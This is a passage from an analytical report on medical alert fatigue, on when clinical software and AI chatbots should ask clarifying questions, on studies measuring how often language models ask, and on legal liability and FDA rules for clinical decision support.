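The hospitals' ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it questioned the ethics of withholding it from the control group. The board later ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group, out of only 52 whose orders had triggered the hard stop, had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient didn't get the preventive doses they needed, and two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Reviewers found no infections or clots caused by the delays. The trial didn't establish how many bleeds the alert had prevented,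 so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

This is a serious warning about questions that block an order until someone answers. It applies less to the hard stop that ISMP recommends for daily methotrexate, because a recorded cancer diagnosis can resolve the question and most patients whose orders trigger the stop should never have had a daily dose. The patients in Philadelphia, by contrast, sometimes needed the blocked drug urgently.

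A milder approach is to make the user do a little work. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested two ways of making clinicians check that they had the right patient's record open. They randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and covered 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group clicked once to confirm the patient's name, gender and age, which were shown on screen. Another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A control group went straight to the order.

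To count errors, the researchers searched for orders that a clinician placed for one patient, promptly withdrew, and then placed for another patient. Of the 223 such events they checked from an earlier period, 170 were wrong-patient orders. Clicking to confirm reduced the odds of one of these events by 16%, and entering the details reduced them by 40%.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a similar result from an eight-week project, where re-entering the patient's identity was associated with a 35% fall in wrong-patient near misses. It also reports that re-entry took 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial and 6.2 in the emergency department, where staff who knew the system well needed 4.0.

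Whether re-entry is worth the time depends on the error rate. If one session in 1,000 involves the wrong patient, re-entry takes 6,600 seconds per 1,000 sessions and prevents 0.4 errors, or about 4.6 hours of staff time per error prevented. A one-second confirming click would take about 1.7 hours per error prevented, but it would prevent far fewer errors. Emergency departments may have an error rate of two per 1,000. With practised staff, re-entry there would take about 1.4 hours per error prevented, which seems well worth the time. However, these figures come from errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, and the errors that do harm are the ones nobody notices. Re-entry may prevent more or fewer of those.

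*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman et al., 2019) randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to open either one patient's record at a time or up to four. The one-record limit was a common safety recommendation with little evidence behind it, and it made no significant difference to wrong-patient orders. By contrast, *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's photograph. Displaying a photograph takes no extra time and interrupts nobody. That study wasn't randomised, though, and patients with a photograph on file may differ from those without one.

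### When to ask if people don't read the question

The basic ask-or-act rule assumed that a doctor who gets a question answers it carefully. Suppose instead that only a fraction *a* of questions get a careful answer, and that in the remaining cases the doctor clicks past and the system's guess stands. Asking then prevents an error only when the guess is wrong and the doctor is paying attention. The system should ask when

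*a* × (1 − *p*) × cost of error > cost of the question

where *p* is still the probability that the guess is right. This is the same as asking whenever *p* is below 1 − cost of the question ÷ (*a* × cost of error). The table uses the earlier costs of 15 seconds for a question, 36,000 for a wrong methotrexate frequency and 300 for a wrong laxative order.

| Share of questions answered carefully | Ask about methotrexate when *p* is below | Ask about the laxative when *p* is below |
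|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9996 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.9992 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.9979 | 0.75 |

When doctors read only a fifth of the questions, the system should accept a laxative order even if it has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. It also should no longer ask about the arthritis patient's methotrexate order, which was 99.86% likely to be weekly, although the earlier advice was to ask. Acting on that guess has an expected loss of 50 seconds. Asking would save all 50 if every doctor read the question, but it saves only 10 if a fifth of them do, which is less than the 15 seconds the question takes. Doctors would have to read about 30% of these questions for asking to save as much time as it takes.

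Having inattentive doctors isn't a reason for a hospital to let the software guess more about dangerous drugs, because the hospital can raise *a*, the share of questions doctors answer carefully, by asking about fewer trivial things. Suppose a system asks 10 questions a day about dangerous orders, each with an expected loss of 360 seconds if the system simply acts, and doctors answer 60% of them carefully. The hospital then adds 100 questions about minor orders, each with an expected loss of 30 seconds. At 60% attention, each new question saves 18 seconds and takes 15, so each one passes the test. But if the extra questions reduce attention to 20%, each question about a dangerous order saves only 72 seconds instead of 216, and each question about a minor order saves 6 seconds, less than the time it takes.

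| | 10 questions a day | 110 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Answered carefully | 60% | 20% |
| Saved on dangerous orders | 2,160 seconds | 720 seconds |
| Saved on minor orders | 0 | 600 seconds |
| Cost of the questions | 150 seconds | 1,650 seconds |
| Net result | 2,010 seconds saved | 330 seconds lost |

The numbers are invented, but a fall from 60% to 20% is plausible. If each extra reminder per visit really causes a 30% drop in acceptance, as Ancker's figures would suggest, three extra reminders cut it to about a third of its original level. Each question therefore takes attention from the others, so a system that assesses its questions one at a time will ask too many.

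Careless answers can also be worse than no answer. The formula assumes that a doctor who isn't paying attention leaves the guess alone, but with two unselected buttons, "once a week" and "every day", the doctor has to click something. If 80% of doctors click without reading and one in 100 of them hits "every day" by accident, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.01 × 36,000 = 288 seconds, far more than the 50 seconds at stake in the original guess. This is a good reason to prefer a weekly default with a hard stop on daily orders where doctors are likely to click in a hurry, and to keep the two buttons for orders whose frequency is in doubt.

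Many doctors read an alert before rejecting it, so an override rate of 80% doesn't mean that *a* is 0.2. A hospital could estimate *a* by running simulated sessions that include some wrong guesses and counting how often doctors correct them when asked. It would have to repeat this after a few months, following Ray and colleagues' advice to look for a lasting fall.

### Whether clarifying questions are different

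Supporters of systems that ask clarifying questions could object that alerts are a poor comparison, because questions differ from alerts in three ways. Each difference offers some protection against fatigue, but less than it seems to. A question comes before the system answers or acts, whereas an alert is usually a warning about an order the doctor has already written. A question also concerns the doctor's own request, and the doctor has to give some information in reply.

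Clinicians rejected most of the reminders in Ancker's study, even though these usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record, before there was a decision to undo. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, suggests why. One participant who received a prompt about a patient's resuscitation status on opening the record said "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal", which was not to update that status. A question about methotrexate that appears while the doctor is ordering the drug fits the task much better. An AI agent that works in the background may lose this advantage, because the doctor could be with another patient by the time it has a question.

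Most drug alerts also concern the user's own request, because they are about the order the doctor has just entered, but that hasn't made doctors read them. Clarifying questions have a further disadvantage, because they ask doctors for a fact they already have, whereas the genetic alerts gave them one they probably lacked. A rheumatologist who has answered "weekly" 200 times will find the next question as pointless as any repeated reminder, even though the system can't predict the answer with certainty.

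Requiring a reply with content is probably the best protection. In Adelman's trial, requiring clinicians to enter the patient's details prevented more than twice as many errors as requiring a click. But the computer already had the correct initials, so it could reject a wrong entry. It can't check the reply to a clarifying question this way, because it asks only when it doesn't have the answer.

People can also supply content without much thought. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which required users to choose a reason if they overrode it. Users overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, most often choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Some of them surely meant it, but anyone in a hurry would pick these reasons too. O'Sullivan and colleagues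 likewise found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" reveal little about why a clinician rejected an alert.

A question with a short typed answer may hold a doctor's attention better than a list, though it takes a few seconds longer. The doctor can't answer "How often should the patient take this?" by clicking the top option. But a doctor who types "daily" out of habit will get a daily order, so the typed answer still needs a check against the diagnosis.

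### AI that filters alerts

Developers are now using AI to decide which alerts a clinician sees, and the same methods could decide which questions to ask. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, covers systems that learn how each prescriber responds and suppress alerts accordingly. So far, the evidence that this is feasible comes only from single-site studies.

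An alert filter that learns from overrides can make clinicians' mistakes permanent. In the outpatient study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although most of the kidney overrides were inappropriate. A filter trained only on what clinicians did would be as likely to remove the useful kidney alerts as the useless allergy alerts. Once the kidney alerts were gone, there would be no overrides in the log to suggest that something had gone wrong.

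Training or programming the filter on facts about the patient is safer. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* identifies false allergy alerts from evidence in the record that the patient has tolerated the drug. This removes alerts for one of the reasons doctors most often give when they override drug allergy alerts, "patient tolerated before", and a pharmacist could check that reason.

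Some of the worst alert fatigue comes from systems that don't use AI. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* studied 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2%. Half of the alerts were about the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Some false alarms occurred because the software looked for interacting drugs over too long a period, which a programmer could presumably fix quickly.

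Muting repeated alerts, as Ancker's results seem to support, can go badly wrong when a patient's condition is changing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a model that repeatedly estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis. In a simulation where staff could mute its alerts for a time, the model's score for distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who developed sepsis often had early false alarms, and muting alerts after these hid the later ones that came when treatment was urgent.

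A "don't ask again" button on a clarifying question would carry the same risk. If a doctor has confirmed that a patient takes methotrexate weekly, the system needn't ask again at the next refill. It should ask again if someone adds a cancer diagnosis or the patient's kidneys start to fail. The muting should therefore end when a relevant fact changes rather than after a set number of hours.

*A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* describes a 2026 design that goes further. It suppresses predictions that the system can't verify or support with similar cases, and it caps the number of alerts for each hospital unit. The cap is a sensible response to 110 questions a day, but it could hold back real emergencies on a night when several patients deteriorate at once, so urgent alerts would have to be exempt.

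Suppressing uncertain cases is harder to defend for clarifying questions than for alerts, because asking is most useful when the system is unsure. If questions must be limited, the system should instead drop those with the least at stake, such as questions about laxatives.

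## How well current AI systems infer and ask

A system can save its questions for dangerous orders only if it can tell when important information is missing. Researchers have tested this ability with patients, doctors and simulated users. The results depend heavily on whether anyone told the model to ask.

### When the user leads

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when members of the public decide what to tell a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The 1,298 UK adults who took part imagined they were the patient, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever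 they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of what to do.

The transcripts show that the information got lost in two places.

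| Stage | Cases in which a relevant condition was named |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second is about 26 percentage points, and better questions could probably reduce it. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

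The drop from the second row to the third is larger, at about 34 points, and it happened after the model had given a correct suggestion. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were right, so participants were only slightly better than the chatbots at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

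Suppose better questions had removed the first loss, but participants still relayed a relevant condition only half the time. They would then have named one in about 48% of cases, roughly what the odds ratio implies for the control group. Perfect questioning might therefore only have helped chatbot users do as well as people without a chatbot. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a model with all the facts might make fewer wrong suggestions, which would make the right one easier to pick out.

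In one pair of conversations, two participants sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent. The participants were also acting out symptoms they didn't have, and someone with a real headache can answer questions that a script doesn't cover.

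### When the system leads

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, is the closest direct test of whether asking helps. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users who wanted to understand their own symptoms to one of five chat agents. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user.

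An agent's answer counted as accurate if its list of up to five possible diagnoses included the one the participant's own clinician had given.

| Agent | How it questioned people | Accuracy | *p* against the user-led agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-led | No instruction to ask anything | About 59% or 47% (see below) | |
| Fixed questions | A standard medical history, in up to six turns | 77.5% (both standard-history agents) | 0.003 |
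| Flexible questions | The same topics, in its own words | 77.5% (both standard-history agents) | < 0.001 |
| Free questions, live answers | Whatever it chose, with an updated list each turn | 72.1% (both free-questioning agents) | 0.003 |
| Free questions, final answer | Whatever it chose, with a list at the end | 72.1% (both free-questioning agents) | 0.022 |

Breda and colleagues say that interviewing made the agents 27.57% more accurate on average. This is a large benefit whether they mean a relative increase, which would put the user-led agent's accuracy at about 59%, or percentage points, which would put it at about 47%.

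Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a usable diagnosis, and a panel of three clinicians assessed 517 of those cases in detail. People who saw a clinician and reported back may differ from the rest. The researchers also excluded conversations with too little information to assess. The user-led agent probably produced more of these, so the comparison may understate the value of asking questions.

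The study measured the accuracy of the agent's list, so it addresses only the first of the two losses in Bean's trial. It can't show whether participants understood the list or remembered the right item on it.

The standard medical history scored 5.4 points higher than questions the model chose for itself, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.235, which implies a range from about 4 points worse to 14 points better). This helps the case for writing requests in advance, because a hospital could supply a list of questions that doctors already learn in medical school. The list covers where a symptom is, when it started, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse. It would be less useful for drug orders, where the missing fact depends on the drug.

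The agents' lists also beat those of clinicians who read the same conversations. In a shorter account of the study, Breda and Sunshine (2026) report that clinicians who didn't know who wrote each list ranked the agent's first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the third expected by chance. But the clinicians who wrote the competing lists couldn't ask questions. The comparison therefore tests reasoning from a finished interview and provides little evidence about who interviews better.

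Patients seem to like being asked questions. The Google team that interviewed 33 people about looking for health information also ran a blinded comparison with another 130, reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues). Each participant discussed a health question of their own with two chatbots in random order, for at least three minutes each. One was an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other used the same model but sought context before settling on an answer. Participants rated the second more helpful, more relevant in its questions, better tailored to them and more efficient, even though it took longer to give a full answer.

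The ratings covered only the experience, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Someone can prefer a chatbot that seems interested in them even if it gives bad advice. Still, one of the free-questioning agents in the Fitbit study was a variant of this chatbot, and it was more accurate than the user-led agent, so people may not have to choose between a chatbot they like and an accurate one.

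Some patients want to be asked more questions. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov et al., 2025) describes an assistant on a national telehealth platform that questions patients and refers them to a specialist. In its first pilot, the average consultation took 2 minutes 13 seconds, and 31% of users said it asked too few questions. Doctors rarely make that complaint about alerts, but they may have dozens of requests to get through in a shift, while a patient has one problem and a strong interest in it.

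A system that asks questions may still fail to recognise what the answers mean. In testing, the assistant's emergency detector caught only 49% of emergencies, at a setting its developers chose to keep false alarms below 2%. A patient in an emergency could answer every question accurately and still not get an urgent warning.

### When doctors search records

Doctors also often make incomplete requests, even when they know the subject well. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), 14 physicians searched a database of intensive-care records by typing ordinary questions, which GPT-5.4 turned into database queries. Each physician used two versions of the software. When a request was unclear, one version asked about it, while the other guessed what the physician meant and explained its interpretation alongside the answer.

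The researchers scripted some of the questions in advance, specifying every detail, and the physicians wrote others based on their own clinical or research interests. Across this study and two pilots that used other models, with 21 participants in total, the software asked for clarification after 40 of 161 freely written questions (24.8%) but only one of 56 scripted ones (1.8%).

In 36% of the exchanges, the software needed criteria for which patients to include, and in another 24% it needed a definition of what to measure. Most of the gaps had little to do with careless wording. For example, a doctor who asks for "the average blood pressure of patients with kidney failure" hasn't said how severe the failure must be, or whether to use the first reading or all of them. A colleague might not ask about these details, but a database query has to specify both.

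Of 42 clarification exchanges, 36 took a single round and four took two or three. The remaining two came at the end of a session, and the participant didn't reply. This is encouraging, because a doctor is much more likely to put up with one question than with a series of them.

The 24.8% figure measures how often the software asked, which may differ from how often it needed to. Some participants complained of too many questions, and the logs wouldn't reveal a wrong guess that nobody noticed. If the rate held in ordinary work, a doctor who typed 40 free-form requests a day would get about ten questions. That seems tolerable if the questions are worth answering, but a short study can't show whether doctors would still read them after six months.

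The physicians preferred the version that asked. They gave it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire and gave the other version 68.2, which is about average for software. Ten of the 14 trusted its results more, and four trusted both equally. Two said they might still use the other version for simple questions that needed a quick answer.

This is weaker evidence against the middle course of guessing and stating the assumption than it first appears, because the version that guessed didn't let physicians reply. They could see a wrong assumption but couldn't correct it in conversation, and their main complaint was that they couldn't check or refine the results. The ratings therefore combine the value of being asked with the value of being able to reply. A fairer test would give both versions a follow-up box and count correct results as well as ratings.

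The study was also small, with only 100 patients in the database, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Its most useful finding may be the gap between scripted and free questions, because it suggests that tests built from complete questions miss much of the problem. The diagnostic trials with GPT-4 had the same weakness.

### How often models ask by default

Without special instructions, models hardly ever ask clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues built a test called VagueBench from real requests to a commercial AI assistant, most of them on general topics. They removed information from complete requests in two stages, first hiding what the user wanted done and then also removing the details, which left something like "Help me work on this article".

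Each of the seven models tested asked about fewer than 11% of the incomplete requests. GPT-5.4 asked about 10.8% of the vaguest ones and 1.6% of those where only the goal was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about 8% to 9% of both kinds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 2% to 4%. Larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones, which fits the explanation that developers have trained models to answer immediately.

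An obvious fix is to tell the model to ask questions. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. They compared it with having the model estimate its uncertainty before each reply, and with the training method described earlier, which rewards each useful question.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks about the vaguest requests | Asks about complete requests |
|---|---|---|
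| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Told to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Estimates its uncertainty | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Trained to ask | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask more questions whether or not the request was vague. Given 100 requests, half of them vague, it would ask roughly 24 necessary questions and 21 unnecessary ones. The trained version would ask roughly 46 necessary questions and three unnecessary ones. For anyone worried about alert fatigue, the number of unnecessary questions matters as much as the number of necessary ones.

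The trained model did much worse on unfamiliar material. On AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions that can have several right answers, it asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous ones. A Google model with the same training asked on 34.4%, and GPT-5.4 on 5.1%. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that a model trained on everyday requests would notice a missing dose frequency.

Prompting had more encouraging results in the record-search study. The researchers designed that software to seek clarification and ran it on GPT-5.4 in the main study and on other models in the pilots. It asked for clarification on about a quarter of the doctors' own questions and almost none of the scripted ones. This suggests that models can follow an instruction to ask without asking indiscriminately, at least in a narrow task such as querying a database. If so, a maker or hospital can get much of the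 benefit from a standing prompt, without retraining the model.

VagueBench relies on simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the results improved and matched the human results only weakly. VagueBench is therefore better evidence of whether models ask questions than of how much the answers would help.

### Asking enough questions

A model that asks questions can still stop too soon. Huang and colleagues tested this with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For each problem, they knew which missing facts would settle the answer, so they could judge a model's questions separately from its final answer.

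Models answered that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Identifying the missing facts was harder still. No model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

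These results differ from those of VagueBench, where models rarely asked at all. This is probably because MT-InfoSeek told the models they could ask, or asked them directly what was missing. A model that identifies missing information when prompted to look for it can still answer without asking in ordinary use.

A poor first question usually did little harm. In logic problems with two or three missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the model's first question was useful with those in which it needed a second attempt to ask a useful one. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that eventually gathered enough information differed by less than five percentage points between the two groups. Continuing to ask questions mattered more as the number of missing facts grew, which is a problem for a hospital that wants to limit questions.

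The order of questions mattered in the medical problems, which follow diagnostic pathways. With pelvic pain, for instance, the next examination depends on whether the pain is recent or long-standing. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they obtained every fact. They also made errors when the researchers gave them the diagnostic pathways word for word.

Asking too few questions is therefore a more serious problem for diagnosis than for most drug orders. The methotrexate order lacks one fact, and models do best when only one is missing. Gentamicin orders need both weight and kidney function, and a model might ask for the weight and go ahead without asking about kidney function. A required field for each would be more reliable.

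Models can also ask questions well but still miss necessary information. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models interview simulated patients based on the records of 437 people who had been in intensive care. An AI evaluator scored the interviews out of five, and physicians checked a sample of its work. GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 for its skill in asking questions but only 2.48 for covering the necessary information. It failed to ask about past medical history in 93% of consultations.

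Some of these omissions matter less if the system can read the record, where much of the history should be. It is harder to excuse that nearly all the models failed to follow up a vague reply in more than 90% of consultations. If a patient who should take methotrexate once a week says "I think I take it most days", a doctor or nurse would ask exactly which days. A model that moves on to the next question would miss a possible dosing error. Niu and colleagues limited the length of each interview, so the models may have done a little better with more time.

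A program separate from the language model can choose which question to ask. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* describes one that uses a map of diseases and symptoms to find the missing fact that would best separate the likely answers. The language model only words the question. The researchers tested this approach with five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,034 symptom descriptions with some facts withheld.

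The models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases with the extra questions, and in at most 11.0% without them. This gap overstates the benefit, because the scoring required the exact name of the diagnosis and three common infections made up two-thirds of the cases. A program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%. Accuracy on the broad type of illness, which rose from 75–84% to 89–91%, is probably a better guide to the benefit.

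The five models also performed almost equally well once they had the missing facts. On diagnoses grouped by a standard medical classification, they all scored between 79% and 81%, compared with between 27% and 46% without the extra questions. At least on this test, a hospital would gain more by improving the questions than by switching to a better model.

Asking extra questions didn't always make the models safer. In a second task, people with a hidden health condition asked whether they could eat a particular food. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 42 of 186 unsafe foods without the extra questions and six with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong approvals rose from five to 26. With less information, it had been cautious and had also restricted more foods unnecessarily. The added information seems to have made it too ready to approve foods.

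### What health benchmarks measure

Developers mostly report a single overall score for health, and only part of it depends on whether a model asks for missing information. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write its 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades each response on accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and how well it follows instructions. Some of the doctors' 48,000 criteria reward a model for seeking information the user has left out.

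OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists recognising when more context is needed as part of good performance in health. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, does about as well as the company's latest frontier models on a combination of health tests, including the newer HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher on that test than the other models and than physicians with unlimited time and web access.

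These results are strong, but a combined score can't show how often a model asks when it should. A model could earn most of the points with accurate, clear and complete answers while rarely asking anything. GPT-5.4 led on HealthBench Professional but asked about hardly any of the incomplete requests in VagueBench.

When graders see only one response at a time, they can also credit a sensible question without knowing whether a real patient would have understood it or whether the model would have used the reply. To compare how well products ask questions, a hospital would need each developer to report separately how often the model asks when a fact is missing and how often it asks when nothing is missing.

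### Drafting orders from speech

AI scribes that turn a consultation into draft orders have to infer nearly everything, because the doctor is talking to the patient. In the 2025 MEDIQA-OE task, the best team scored 81.8 out of 100, which is roughly what a system would score if it missed 18 of every 100 spoken orders and invented about as many. That score combines very different kinds of errors. The examples in this table are made up.

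| What the doctor says | What the draft might get wrong | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's keep your methotrexate where it is" | It guesses the dose or the frequency | Reading the current prescription |
| "If your liver tests get worse, we'll stop the methotrexate" | It stops the drug today | Separating plans from decisions |
| "We could do an MRI, but let's try physiotherapy first" | It orders the MRI | Using the whole sentence |
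| "Fifteen milligrams, once a week" | It records 50 mg | Comparing the dose with the last one |
| "And we'll check your blood count next month" | It leaves out the test | Checking the draft against the transcript |

Asking the doctor would help in only some of these cases. In the first row, the answer is already in the record, so a question would waste the doctor's time. In the second and third, the doctor's statement is clear and complete, so a model that drafts the wrong order has misunderstood it and probably wouldn't ask. The misheard dose is the best candidate for a question, because the transcript differs from the record and only the doctor knows whether the change was deliberate.

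In Cohen and colleagues' study of AI-drafted notes, the model sometimes left out facts in the transcript. If a model leaves out an order in the same way, a blood test the doctor promised may never be arranged. A missing order may be harder to catch than a wrong dose, because a doctor reviewing a list of drafted orders sees only the orders on it.

Scribes have one advantage over order screens: they can collect questions and present them together when the doctor reviews the draft, while an order screen has to interrupt the doctor at the moment of ordering. But Penda's clinicians found it awkward to change a plan after explaining it to the patient, and a patient who has left can't say which day she takes her tablets. The best time to ask is probably just before the end of the visit, while the patient is still in the room.

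## Who answers in law when intent is misread

If a scribe leaves out a blood test, or an order screen turns one tablet into 38, somebody has to compensate the patient and somebody has to prevent the next error, but they needn't be the same party. A court can make a software maker pay even though the hospital could fix the screen sooner, and a medical board can discipline a doctor who had no control over the software. People who agree on how to prevent these errors can therefore still disagree about who it is fair to hold responsible.

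### Three ways to assign the burden

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. His argument can be applied to the Septra overdose in San Francisco. If doctors spend three seconds checking the unit on each of a million children's orders a year, the checks take about 830 hours every year, and some doctors will still miss the error. If the software maker can display "38.5 tablets" beside the dose after 200 hours of programming, it can avoid the accident far more cheaply, and Calabresi's rule would put the cost on the maker.

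American courts sometimes apply a related test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

This is the legal form of the ask-or-act rule. With a 1% chance of a wrong methotrexate frequency, a 15-second question prevents an expected loss of 360 seconds. Software that guesses omits a precaution expected to save 24 times as much time as it takes. Courts rarely make such precise calculations, and someone would have to show that the maker knew, or should have known, about the 1% risk.

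Calabresi's principle is hard to apply here because the party that could have avoided the error most cheaply changes from one error to the next. It may be the maker when a unit is confusing, the hospital when a default is bad, and the doctor when nobody else knows the purpose. An injured patient can't easily tell which party it was.

Another principle puts the burden on whoever profits. Suppose an AI scribe records "fifteen milligrams" of methotrexate as "fifty", and the doctor misses the error. The company that sells the scribe earns money from every accurate draft, so it seems fair for the company to pay for the errors. It can also spread the cost across visits, since a $1 million payment for every million visits adds a dollar to the price of each. But the hospital profits too if the scribe lets its doctors see more patients, and a company that can pass the cost on has less reason to fix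 the fault.

In medicine, whoever signs an order has long been responsible for it. A doctor who reads "methotrexate 15 mg daily" in a draft order for a patient with arthritis has the knowledge to see that the dose should be weekly and the authority to refuse to sign. The patient can also hold one identifiable person to account, instead of facing three parties who blame each other.

Holding the signer responsible is reasonable when they could have seen the error, but much less so when the scribe has left out an order and nothing on the screen shows the omission. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

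### Design first, training last

Device regulation comes closest to Calabresi's principle. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer has to consider remedies in a fixed order:

1. Make the design inherently safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or to the way it is made.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

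The 2016 human factors guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same order of preference, and the European Union's medical device regulation makes that order law.

For methotrexate, a safe design might leave "daily" off the ordinary order screen, so that cancer specialists order daily doses from a separate chemotherapy screen. A hard stop on daily orders would be a protective measure, while a warning in the manual or a guide to writing better prompts would be safety information. Although a guide is cheap, the manufacturer must first reduce the risk as far as it reasonably can through design and protective measures, because those protect even a tired doctor who has never opened the manual.

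Regulators also write "use error" instead of "user error." In the FDA's human factors guidance, a use error is an act, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user didn't expect. That result must have some cause besides a device failure and be capable of causing harm. The San Francisco resident's order fits this definition because the resident expected one tablet, the software worked as the hospital had configured it, and the patient had a seizure. The definition leaves open whether the resident was careless, so an investigator can record the event and look for its causes without first deciding whom to blame.

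The term fits some mistakes less well. A new doctor who orders methotrexate daily, believing it is a daily tablet, gets the order they expected. A manufacturer could still foresee that mistake and design against it.

### Clinical AI outside the device rules

These duties apply only to products that count as medical devices, and much clinical software doesn't. Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency now interprets the exemption. As law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, it replaces a version from 2022. Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

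1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

The new guidance is less strict about software that offers a single recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will use "enforcement discretion" where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such products, although it could change its mind. The table applies the criteria to four versions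 of a methotrexate tool.

| What the tool does | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| Suggests "once weekly" to the doctor and cites the arthritis diagnosis | Free of the device rules in practice |
| Suggests "once weekly" to the doctor without giving a reason | A device, because the doctor can't review the basis |
| Places the order without a doctor | A device, because it no longer just supports a decision |
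| Tells a patient how often to take the tablets | Generally a device |

The last row follows the training organisation CITI Program, which describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". General chatbots may still not count as devices, because device status depends on what the maker intends the product for. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can say it isn't intended for diagnosis, even if millions of people use it that way.

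The fourth criterion helps guard against silent assumptions, since a tool can't easily meet it without disclosing its guess about intent. But the exemption relies on doctors to review what the software shows them, and because of automation bias, their review is a weak substitute for the safety work required of device makers.

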